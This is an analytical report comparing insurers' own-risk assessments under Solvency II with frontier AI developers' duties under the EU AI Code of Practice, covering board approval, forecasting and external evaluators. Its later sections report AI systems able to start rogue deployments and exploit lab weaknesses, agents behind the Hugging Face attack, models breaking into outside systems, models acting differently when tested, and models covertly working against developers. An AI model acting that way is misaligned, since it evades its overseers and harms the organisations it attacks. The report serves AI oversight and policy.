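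A similar division would suit developers. The board, or a committee with independent members, would approve the Framework. It would also approve any Model Report where the model had reached a new systemic risk tier, or where a small change in the safety margin would reverse the conclusion. Executives could approve other reports and send them to the committee. Directors would then spend their time on the few releases where their judgement could make a difference, and routine updates wouldn't have to wait for a meeting.

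### Who approves at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three companies have given their boards quite different roles.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) left the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. They decided whether a model's abilities called for stronger safeguards and whether the safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead, they shared their decisions and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors.

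Anthropic's 2025 policy gave neither the board nor the Trust an explicit veto over a release. The board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. An insurer's board similarly approves the ORSA policy, but it also approves the assessment's results, whereas Anthropic's board received the results of Anthropic's assessments. The current version, 3.4, may divide these powers differently.

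Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

The committee's legal position became stronger when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under terms announced by Delaware's attorney general, it remains a committee of the non-profit that controls the business, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Nothing in Commitment 8 gives a board as much power. However, releases don't automatically need the committee's approval, so it has to choose to intervene. OpenAI also plans to revise its safety rules, which could change the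 steps before a decision reaches the committee.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 provided for "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as the company's AGI Safety Council and a compliance council at Google, to review its response when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. If a model had reached such a level, one of these bodies had to find the safety case adequate before general release. Neither of the other two policies gave this approval to a separate body, even an internal one. The framework gave no explicit role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

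OpenAI's committee is the easiest of these bodies to recognise as board-level oversight under the Code's presumption. Anthropic could point to its board or argue that the Trust is a suitable independent body. Google might need to show that a board committee or another independent body oversees its councils.

### The board committee in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord provides for a board committee at each company, internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

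The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). It adds little for OpenAI, which already has a board committee for safety. It could matter more at Meta, which hasn't signed the Code and so hasn't taken on the duties in Commitment 8.

The value of the new committees will depend on their powers. A company could keep its promise to form a committee but brief it only once a quarter, and the committee might then learn about a dangerous model after its release. To be useful, a committee would at least need to see the risk assessment before launch, hear directly from the executive who monitors the risk, and be able to postpone the release.

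## How far ahead must each report look?

An ORSA commonly looks three to five years ahead, and from 2027 many insurers will also have to consider much longer climate scenarios. Developers that sign the Code describe their plans for the next six months, check their rules against the coming 12 months, and estimate when their models will pass the next risk tier, however far off that is. Insurers can look further ahead because premiums, claims and investments usually change slowly enough to project in euros, while an AI company may not know what next year's model will be able to do.

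### The insurer's business plan

Because the SCR covers only one year, an insurer that meets it at the end of 2026 may still be unable to afford the growth it plans for 2029. Under EIOPA's guidelines, the insurer should therefore take a medium-term or long-term view of its overall solvency needs and analyse its own funds over the whole business planning period. The insurer chooses the length of that period.

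Suppose a property insurer has own funds of €160 million and an SCR of €100 million, so its solvency ratio is 160%. The law requires 100%, but the board has set a tolerance limit of 130%. The insurer plans to sell more policies, so it expects its SCR to rise by €10 million a year. It expects profits to add €5 million a year to its own funds. The table compares this plan with one in which a storm costs the insurer €40 million in year 2.

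| € million | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Own funds needed for a ratio of 130% | 130 | 143 | 156 | 169 |
| Own funds as planned | 160 | 165 | 170 | 175 |
| Solvency ratio as planned | 160% | 150% | 142% | 135% |
| Own funds with the storm | 160 | 165 | 130 | 135 |
| Solvency ratio with the storm | 160% | 150% | 108% | 104% |
| Shortfall against the limit | none | none | 26 | 34 |

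Even without a storm, the insurer only just stays within its own limit over the three years. Own funds grow by 9%, while the SCR grows by 30%. If both continued at the same pace for another year, own funds would be €180 million and the SCR €140 million, a ratio of 129%. The insurer would then breach its limit without suffering any loss, but it would see this only if its plan covered a fourth year.

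EIOPA also wants insurers to check when they must repay any debts that count as own funds. If €10 million of this insurer's own funds came from a bond that matured in year 3, and the insurer didn't replace it, the planned ratio that year would fall from 135% to 127%.

### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

The storm in the table is a simple stress test. It cuts own funds in year 2 from €170 million to €130 million. With an SCR of €120 million, the ratio is then 108%. In year 3, another €5 million of profit raises own funds to €135 million, but the SCR has grown to €130 million, so the ratio drops to 104%. The example assumes the storm changes neither the SCR nor later profits.

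The insurer still meets the legal minimum, but it is well below its own limit. To meet that limit in year 2, it would need 1.3 × 120, or €156 million, so it is €26 million short. In year 3 it would need 1.3 × 130, or €169 million, so it is €34 million short. The gap widens by €8 million although nothing else has gone wrong, because the €10 million rise in the SCR increases the own funds needed by €13 million, while the plan adds only €5 million.

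The insurer could close the gap in year 3 by raising €34 million. Alternatively, it could cut its risks until the SCR was no more than €104 million (135 divided by 1.3), €26 million less than planned. That might mean buying more reinsurance or giving up most of its growth. It is better to compare these options now than after a storm, when investors may be reluctant to invest and reinsurance may be expensive.

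The 2014 objections to EIOPA's documentation rules also covered stress tests. EIOPA replied that insurers can't plan for possible developments without analysing scenarios, and can't be properly prepared unless some of those scenarios are highly unfavourable. But the guidelines let each insurer choose its scenarios. If this insurer had tested a loss of €5 million instead of €40 million, it would have stayed above its limit in all three years.

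A reverse stress test starts from failure, which leaves the insurer less room to choose a comfortable scenario. Suppose the insurer defines failure as falling below its SCR in year 3. Its planned own funds exceed the SCR by €45 million that year, so any larger loss would cause failure. The insurer then looks for events that could make it lose that much, such as a single enormous storm, or a €26 million storm followed by a €20 million fall in the value of the shares it holds. The combination might be more likely, but nobody would find it if the claims and investment departments each tested only their own worst case.

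How the insurer defines failure still matters. If it counted only the loss of all €175 million of its own funds, the test might produce events so extreme that the board would ignore them.

Europe's actuaries have an interest in keeping the one-year and longer views separate. According to Hadjistyllis, their association's response to the 2026 consultation on shortening the guidelines asked EIOPA to keep its guidance on the one-year horizon of internal models. If insurers included longer-term assumptions in the SCR, comparing it with overall solvency needs would reveal less.

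### Economic and climate scenarios from 2027

The European Union's amending Directive will require every ORSA to analyse the state of the economy and how it might develop. The analysis must cover at least interest rates, credit spreads, market indices, inflation, links with other financial firms, and events such as pandemics that could affect insurers. Smaller and less complex insurers can do a simpler analysis.

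An insurer will also have to assess whether it could pay its debts on time under stress. This differs from having enough capital. If the property insurer owed €40 million in storm claims within a month but could raise only €15 million in cash by then, it would be €25 million short even with a solvency ratio of 108%.

A supervisor can ask an insurer for further analysis but must give reasons. The insurer may have to consider problems across the whole market, such as many insurers buying the same assets, and whether its own activities could become a source of systemic risk in the financial sense. Small and non-complex insurers are exempt, as are others with their supervisor's approval. Under the Directive's recitals, supervisors should combine the results and tell insurers what to consider in future ORSAs, so an insurer may learn about dangers it couldn't see in its own accounts.

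The climate rules require insurers to look furthest ahead. An insurer with material exposure to climate change must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one in which warming stays below 2°C and another in which it is significantly higher. At least every three years, it must analyse how each would affect its business. Small and non-complex insurers must assess their exposure but don't need the scenarios. The Directive doesn't define "long-term" in years.

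Strict climate policy might reduce the value of the property insurer's bonds in oil companies, while high warming might make some coastal houses too expensive to insure. The insurer can prepare for both scenarios without deciding which is more likely or predicting the temperature in 2060.

### What developers must forecast

The Code's four main forward-looking elements are in the Framework, its yearly assessment and the Model Report. This table follows the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text.

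| Where | How far ahead | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, Measure 1.1 | No fixed limit | Estimates of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached |
| Framework assessment, Measure 1.3 | 12 months | An assessment of whether its rules suit the way it expects to develop, sell and use its models |
| Model Report, Measure 7.3 | Six months | An outline of planned development, likely changes in the models and new safeguards |
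| Model Report, Measure 7.2 | No fixed limit | Foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold |

The tier timelines are the closest equivalent to the insurer's projected solvency ratio, because both estimate when a measured quantity will cross a threshold. The developer can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can use surveys or forecasts produced with other developers. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. After releasing a model, it must make its best efforts to gather information that would improve the estimates.

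In the earlier example, a model scores 42% on a test where the next tier begins at 50%. If newer models gain between 2 and 8 percentage points each quarter, one of them should reach the tier in 3 to 12 months. But with a safety margin of 5 points, the developer must apply the stricter safeguards from 45%, which is only 3 points away. At the same rates, a model could reach 45% in about one to four and a half months. The date reported under Measure 1.1 is when a model will pass the tier, so a developer that scheduled its safeguards by that date could be more than seven months late.

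The timeline covers models the developer will "have", whether or not it intends to sell them. The timeline could therefore give the AI Office an early sign of a dangerous internal model, although it wouldn't contain that model's test results. Its usefulness depends on where the developer sets the tiers, since a developer can make the next tier look distant by defining it in terms of far-fetched capabilities.

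The six-month outline is more concrete. The developer describes the techniques and assets it intends to use, how future models may differ from current ones, and the new safeguards it plans. According to the Code's recitals, the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change, so a developer can change its plans without breaking a commitment.

Under Measure 4.2, a developer that can reasonably foresee a model's risks soon becoming unacceptable can't go ahead until it has taken measures to keep them acceptable. The property insurer sees a possible breach of its limit three years away, so it has some time to choose a remedy. The Code doesn't define "soon", but a developer that expects to reach a tier in two months would struggle to justify having no safeguards ready.

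### Conditions that would defeat the justification

A developer can find the conditions for Measure 7.2 the way an insurer runs a reverse stress test. Suppose a developer expects criminals to make 1,000 serious attempts a month to use its model for cyberattacks, and its filters block 99% of them. Ten attempts a month succeed, and the developer has argued that the risk is acceptable if no more than 50 do.

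Working backwards, the developer would find that the argument fails if the filters block less than 95% of attempts, or if the number of attempts rises above 5,000. It would also fail if attempts rose to slightly more than 2,500 and the blocking rate fell to 98%. Neither change looks alarming alone, so a developer that listed only the two extreme cases would miss the combination, just as the insurer's departments might miss a storm followed by a fall in share prices.

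The insurer has a clearer starting point because it can define failure as a solvency ratio below the legal threshold of 100%, while the developer starts from its own argument. If that argument is vague, the conditions for failure will be vague too. "A significant increase in misuse" could mean almost anything. If the condition were a blocking rate below 95% on a monthly test, the developer and the AI Office would know when to act.

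The Code also limits the list to "reasonably foreseeable" conditions. A reverse stress test, by contrast, can include events the insurer considers very unlikely, as long as they would be bad enough. A developer might leave out the theft of its model by a hostile government as too remote, even though theft could make all its filters useless. The safer reading is that a developer can foresee such a theft even if it doesn't expect one.

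The Code's version has more force in one respect, because a listed condition can trigger an update to the Model Report if it occurs. An insurer's policy must describe the circumstances that would call for an off-cycle ORSA, but the guidelines don't require those circumstances to include the events from its reverse stress tests.

### The timelines developers have published

Developers have mostly written publicly about future capabilities in forms other than the dated estimates described in Measure 1.1. The public may see those estimates only in summary.

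AI developers sometimes use model reports to warn about upcoming models. In the February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 three months later, as a precaution. In the system card for its research tool deep research, also from February, OpenAI said it expected models to reach the High level in biology in the near future. It began treating ChatGPT agent as High that July.

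In its April 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google said that revisions in the next few months might reach a critical level of cyber capability. When it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, Google reported that the model had not reached any critical level.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings proved useful, but the accuracy of all three companies' statements is hard to judge. Google's statement wasn't wrong, because something can be possible and still not happen. "Substantial" might mean 30% or 80%, and "the near future" has no end date. If an insurer told its supervisor only that it might need more capital in the near future, it would have to redo its ORSA.

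The companies' longer-range statements give more precise dates. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that if the current trend continues, AI systems could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, and Anthropic gave no probability that the trend will continue.

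Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came closer to the form the Code calls for. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026), he put the probability that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Readers can check those numbers later. But Clark didn't estimate when Anthropic would pass a particular tier, so his forecast couldn't replace the company's own timeline.

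### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's experience with cyber capabilities shows that the interval between two levels can be short. In its Preparedness Framework, a model is at the High level if it removes major obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. A model at the Critical level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, 208 days after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, OpenAI named Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

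A 12-month outlook from early February would have covered the whole interval. A six-month outline would have ended on 5 August, two days before OpenAI's warning, but it should still have mentioned Astra if OpenAI was already planning the model. Without a published estimate from February, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI expected to reach Critical so soon.

The 208 days are an imperfect measure of technical progress, because OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High partly out of caution and defines both levels itself. One interval is also weak evidence of how long the next will be.

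OpenAI may now have a more immediate problem. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, but OpenAI's April 2025 framework has only two levels, with none above Critical. If OpenAI uses the same levels in the Framework it gives the AI Office, it needs to add a tier for cyber offence before it can estimate when its models will pass that tier.

### How expert forecasts have fared

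Outside experts have often expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that included questions on AI. The superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting other subjects, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

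In another FRI study, closer to the risks the Code covers, specialists in biology and biosecurity predicted when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most answered 2030 or later, but tests indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. A developer that had relied on such a survey for its biological risk timeline would have expected this capability at least five years too late.

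FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason for caution about using surveys, which the Code permits, at least unless the developer corrects for past errors.

Longer forecasts are harder to learn from. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. Unless AI reaches that level early, nobody will be able to check the forecast for a long time.

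People who build AI can make the opposite mistake. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, eight months after that period ended, Anthropic put Claude's share of its own merged code at more than 80%, and most other companies have less reason to use Claude for everything. Both the pessimists and the optimists in these examples were predicting scores or usage, which are easier to measure than the probability of a serious cyberattack.

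### Which past forecasts insurers can check

Insurers get regular practice at checking forecasts because Solvency II requires them to compare their estimates of future claims with what happens. If the property insurer set aside €50 million for last year's claims, has since paid €30 million and now expects to pay another €26 million, its original estimate now looks €6 million too low. It can repeat the comparison for each type of policy and each year to look for a pattern in its errors.

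An insurer can also check its business plan against its results. If own funds reach only €158 million in year 1 instead of the planned €165 million, the board can ask whether claims, investments or optimistic sales targets explain the €7 million shortfall. Under the new climate rules, insurers must also consider how well their earlier scenario tools performed, although they may wait decades to learn which scenario was closer to what happened.

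The SCR, the most important figure in the regime, is much harder to check. If the SCR calculation is right, an insurer that holds exactly its SCR has a 95% chance of going ten years without a loss larger than its capital (0.995¹⁰). If the true risk is four times as high, at 2% a year, it still has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰). Ten years without such a loss are therefore only weak evidence that the SCR is high enough. Supervisors can pool results from many insurers, but one recession may hit them all, so the results aren't independent.

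Projections can also fail because they describe the wrong event. The standard formula treats a pandemic as a risk to life and health insurers, but in 2020 restaurants and shops that governments had closed claimed under business interruption policies. Many insurers disputed the claims, and in January 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that many of the policies provided cover. Insurers couldn't have predicted how a court would interpret their contracts by studying influenza deaths, even over a long period.

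The Italian life insurer Eurovita failed in 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of bonds and gave customers a reason to withdraw their savings and invest them elsewhere. Italy's supervisor had to freeze withdrawals. Another mistake to guard against is testing higher interest rates and mass withdrawals separately, because an insurer can pass both tests and still fail when the two happen together. This is one reason to welcome the new analysis of whether insurers can pay under stress.

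### Checking a developer's forecasts

The Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that the safety margin must cover, though it does not expressly require a developer to check how accurate its old timelines were. A developer that had repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it expected would therefore have a reason to use a wider margin. The AI Office can also use the Framework's changelog to compare a new timeline with the old one.

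A single year of timelines would be weak evidence of whether a developer's estimates are accurate. Suppose a developer gives each of the four specified risks a 20% chance of reaching a new tier within 12 months, and two of them do. If its estimates were right and the risks were independent, two or more would still reach a new tier about 18% of the time. In practice the chance is probably higher, because one unusually capable model can reach a new tier on several risks at once.

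Frequent releases could let AI developers check their predictions sooner than insurers can. If a developer predicted the next model's score on one test for each of the four specified risks, four new models would produce 16 checks. Anthropic released four models in less than four months in 2026, while an insurer would need four years to compare four annual plans with their results. The developer would have to record its predictions, with ranges and probabilities, before testing each model. The predictions would also cover sudden jumps, which matter most, less well than ordinary improvements.

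For those, the EU's climate scenarios are a better template than its solvency ratios. The AI Office could ask every developer to consider one scenario in which it reaches the next tier in seven months, as OpenAI did in cyber, and another in which this takes two years. A developer that needed nine months to build the required safeguards would be ready in the slower scenario but two months late in the faster one. It could then start work early or plan to hold the model back for two months, without knowing which scenario was more likely.

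## Who challenges the firm's own assessment?

An insurer's own staff do most of the checking of its ORSA, and no EU rule requires an outside review. A developer that signs the Code must normally let independent outsiders test its model before release. These testers usually see one model for a few weeks, though, while an insurer's internal reviewers can look at the whole firm all year.

### Inside the insurer

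Solvency II requires every insurer to have risk-management, actuarial and internal audit functions. A function is a set of tasks with someone responsible for it, so either a large department or a single person can perform it.

The risk-management function usually runs the ORSA. It collects figures from underwriters and investment managers, questions them, and assembles the assessment that the board later challenges. At the invented trade credit insurer, this team would argue that the correlation between the two main risks is 0.75 rather than 0.25. The team can challenge other departments, but it is a poor judge of the ORSA as a whole because the team wrote most of it.

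Under EIOPA's ORSA guidelines, the actuarial function should advise on whether the insurer would comply continuously with the rules on technical provisions, and identify the risks that arise from uncertainty in calculating them. An error in the provisions directly changes own funds. If the trade credit insurer has own funds of €130 million against a requirement of €103 million, its ratio is about 126%. If its technical provisions are €10 million too low, the correct figure for own funds is €120 million and the ratio is about 117%. But the actuarial function also coordinates the calculation of the provisions, so the actuaries may be commenting on their own work.

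Internal audit is the most independent of the three. Article 47 of the Directive requires it to be objective and independent of the operational functions, and to report its findings to the board. An internal auditor would normally check whether staff followed the ORSA policy and used reliable data, but wouldn't recalculate the capital. The article doesn't specify how often internal audit must examine the ORSA, so several years could pass between reviews.

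### Outside checks on insurers

A qualified outsider should be able to evaluate an ORSA from its record, but neither Article 45 nor the guidelines require the insurer to get an outside evaluation. Insurers that hire consultants to review their ORSA generally do so by choice.

Outside auditors examine some of the figures behind the insurer's own assessment. They audit the insurer's annual accounts, and Article 72 of the Directive requires them to tell the supervisor promptly about certain serious problems, including a breach of the SCR. From 2027, the amended Directive will also require most insurers to have an auditor check the Solvency II balance sheet they publish. This should catch an asset with the wrong value, but it won't test whether the insurer's business plan is realistic or its stress tests are severe enough.

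Some countries go further, such as Germany, which already requires an audit of the solvency balance sheet. Ireland comes closer to requiring a review of the ORSA itself. Its central bank requires the head of the actuarial function to give the board an opinion on each ORSA, including whether the stress scenarios are adequate. But that person can be an employee, so the rule doesn't guarantee an external check. Supervisors can also demand information from outside experts under Article 35, though this isn't routinely part of an ORSA.

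### External evaluators under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code (Future of Life Institute copy) requires independent external evaluators to test a model for systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. They must have significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. A specialist in biological weapons may know little about manipulation, so a developer will probably need more than one evaluator to cover the four specified risks.

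The developer can do without an external evaluator if its model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than an earlier model. The only other exception is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one.

A developer that searches for an evaluator and finds none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which should make it more cautious. In the earlier example, a model scored 42% on a test where the next tier began at 50%, and the developer allowed 5 percentage points for uncertainty. If it added 4 points for the missing evaluator, the total would be 51%, and the stricter safeguards would apply. But the Code doesn't specify how much to add, and adding 2 points would leave the total at 49%, below the next tier.

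The developer must give external evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the test, access can include the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations, and a version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because safeguards can block answers the model could otherwise produce. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most risks with most methods. The Code also bars the developer from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and the model's responses without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to prepare a model for a particular test.

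Twenty business days is a long time at the current pace of releases. Ignoring public holidays, 20-day tests of Anthropic's two September releases would have had to start by 4 August for Claude Fable 5.1 and by 25 August for Claude Opus 5.5, so they would have overlapped by a week. A developer that also needed a 20-day public call would have to start looking for an evaluator at least eight weeks before release.

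### How the findings reach the AI Office

The developer must attach any available reports from the external evaluators to its Model Report, and explain why it chose those evaluators and whether and how their input affected its decision to proceed. It must also either describe the access and resources it gave them or arrange for them to give the AI Office this information directly when the developer submits the Model Report. Direct reporting is better because evaluators who had too little time or access can say so without going through the developer.

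The developer has to attach only evaluator reports that are "available", and Appendix 3.5 doesn't expressly require an evaluator to write one. Even then, the developer has to attach a report only if doing so respects existing confidentiality agreements and the evaluator's control over publication. An evaluator could therefore give its findings to the developer in a meeting, and the AI Office might see only the developer's description. An insurer's auditor has a legal duty to warn the supervisor about serious problems, but the Code doesn't require evaluators to warn the AI Office.

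Outside security reviews are less certain to happen than outside tests of the model. The Code calls for regular independent security reviews if the developer's internal expertise is inadequate, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

### Access after release

Testing can continue once the model is on the market. Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions on the market, the model's written reasoning where available, and the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. The developer must publish its criteria for selecting these evaluators. Similarly safe or safer models are again exempt.

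The Code also bars the developer from taking legal or technical action against evaluators for testing or publishing. This protection applies only if evaluators don't disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats, and if they follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses. That procedure normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings.

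Six weeks gives the developer time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it. But at Anthropic's recent pace of releases, a finding about one model could appear after its successor had gone on sale. The finding might still be useful if the two models had similar safeguards.

### What outside evaluators have found

In May 2026, METR published a study of the risks from AI models inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies could start "minimal rogue deployments", meaning that they could begin running on a small scale for their own purposes. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and found several weaknesses that a model could exploit. The conclusion concerns what models are able to do rather than what they have done. It also covers models that outsiders may not yet know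 exist, for which a test shortly before release would come too late.

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with the research group Redwood Research. Because they were studying an actual incident, the investigators could establish roughly how many agents took part, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that METR was also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems.

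Earlier reviews give more detail about the terms on which outsiders work. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to questions, and interviewed key employees. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI supplied some of the model's written reasoning and background information. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by the routes it had examined, but its argument relied partly on OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the published text.

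OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, using less restricted models and information about how the safeguards worked. The Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. This is good evidence that outsiders can find faults the developer missed, but it doesn't show how many faults remained.

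### Can an evaluator chosen by the developer be independent?

Developers choose their own evaluators, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts say this puts the evaluators' independence in doubt. An evaluator that wants more work may soften its criticism, and a developer can pick the evaluator whose past reports were least critical.

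The Code's definition of an independent external evaluator answers part of this objection. The evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. An evaluator that lets the developer rewrite its conclusions would fail this test, but the definition still lets the developer choose the evaluator.

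"Dependence" is also an awkward measure of a conflict of interest. Suppose a small non-profit clearly depends on one developer, which provides half of its €4 million budget. A consultancy with revenue of €50 billion looks independent because it could absorb the loss of a €20 million testing contract. But if it hopes to sell €500 million of other services with the same developer's help, it has more to lose from a harsh report than the non-profit does.

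Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator raises this problem. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, as Tom's Guide reported. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, may have the right skills and do honest work. Even so, Anthropic would find it hard to argue to the AI Office that Accenture is an independent external evaluator under the Code.

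Non-profits with their own money have an advantage here. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Evaluators also need good security. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, including the theft of a key for accessing public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but evaluators with deeper access will be more attractive targets, so the Code is right to make information security a condition.

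Insurers choose and pay their auditors too, and EU audit law limits the resulting conflict of interest. An auditor normally has to step down after ten years, and its fees for other services may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years. In Germany, the supervisor can also demand a different auditor. The AI Office could adopt similar limits, and a right to reject evaluators would address the problem of firms choosing their own more directly than a longer definition of independence would.

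### Insiders and outsiders

A second review is most useful when it doesn't miss the same things as the first. Suppose a developer's own team misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time and an outside evaluator misses it 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 6% of the time. If the evaluator reuses the developer's tests and assumptions, both could miss it almost 20% of the time, and the second review would add very little.

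An insurer's internal auditor can compare departments, follow a problem over several years and talk to colleagues informally, but has a salary and a career to protect. Outsiders have less to fear from challenging the firm, but they may not know which questions to ask. That lack of inside knowledge matters in AI because some risks depend on how the company uses a model as well as on the model itself.

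Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack in July, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, added that the dangers may also lie in a company's procedures and that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as an employee. Apollo has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells services in this field, but its argument fits the July attack well.

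### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

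Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This arrangement is a clear improvement on the GPT-5 review, where OpenAI had to approve the text.

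Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, but needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has also planned an intermediate level, at which evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval. Readers therefore need to know what an evaluator was allowed to see and publish before relying on a favourable report.

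Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of examiners. Six people cannot do a complete audit, but they can investigate a few well-chosen questions. The difference in authority matters more than the difference in numbers, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order changes, while METR can only report what it finds.

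### OpenAI's more limited access

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. The table draws on their announcements and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
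| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site, with findings for OpenAI and the public |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

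Mowshowitz noted that Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than an outside check. The other three projects are closer to what Altman promised, but their assessors have narrower access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff and none could read the company's internal messages.

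Apollo's terms show how such limits could affect a report. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't access the logs, Apollo can't report the failure. It can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing.

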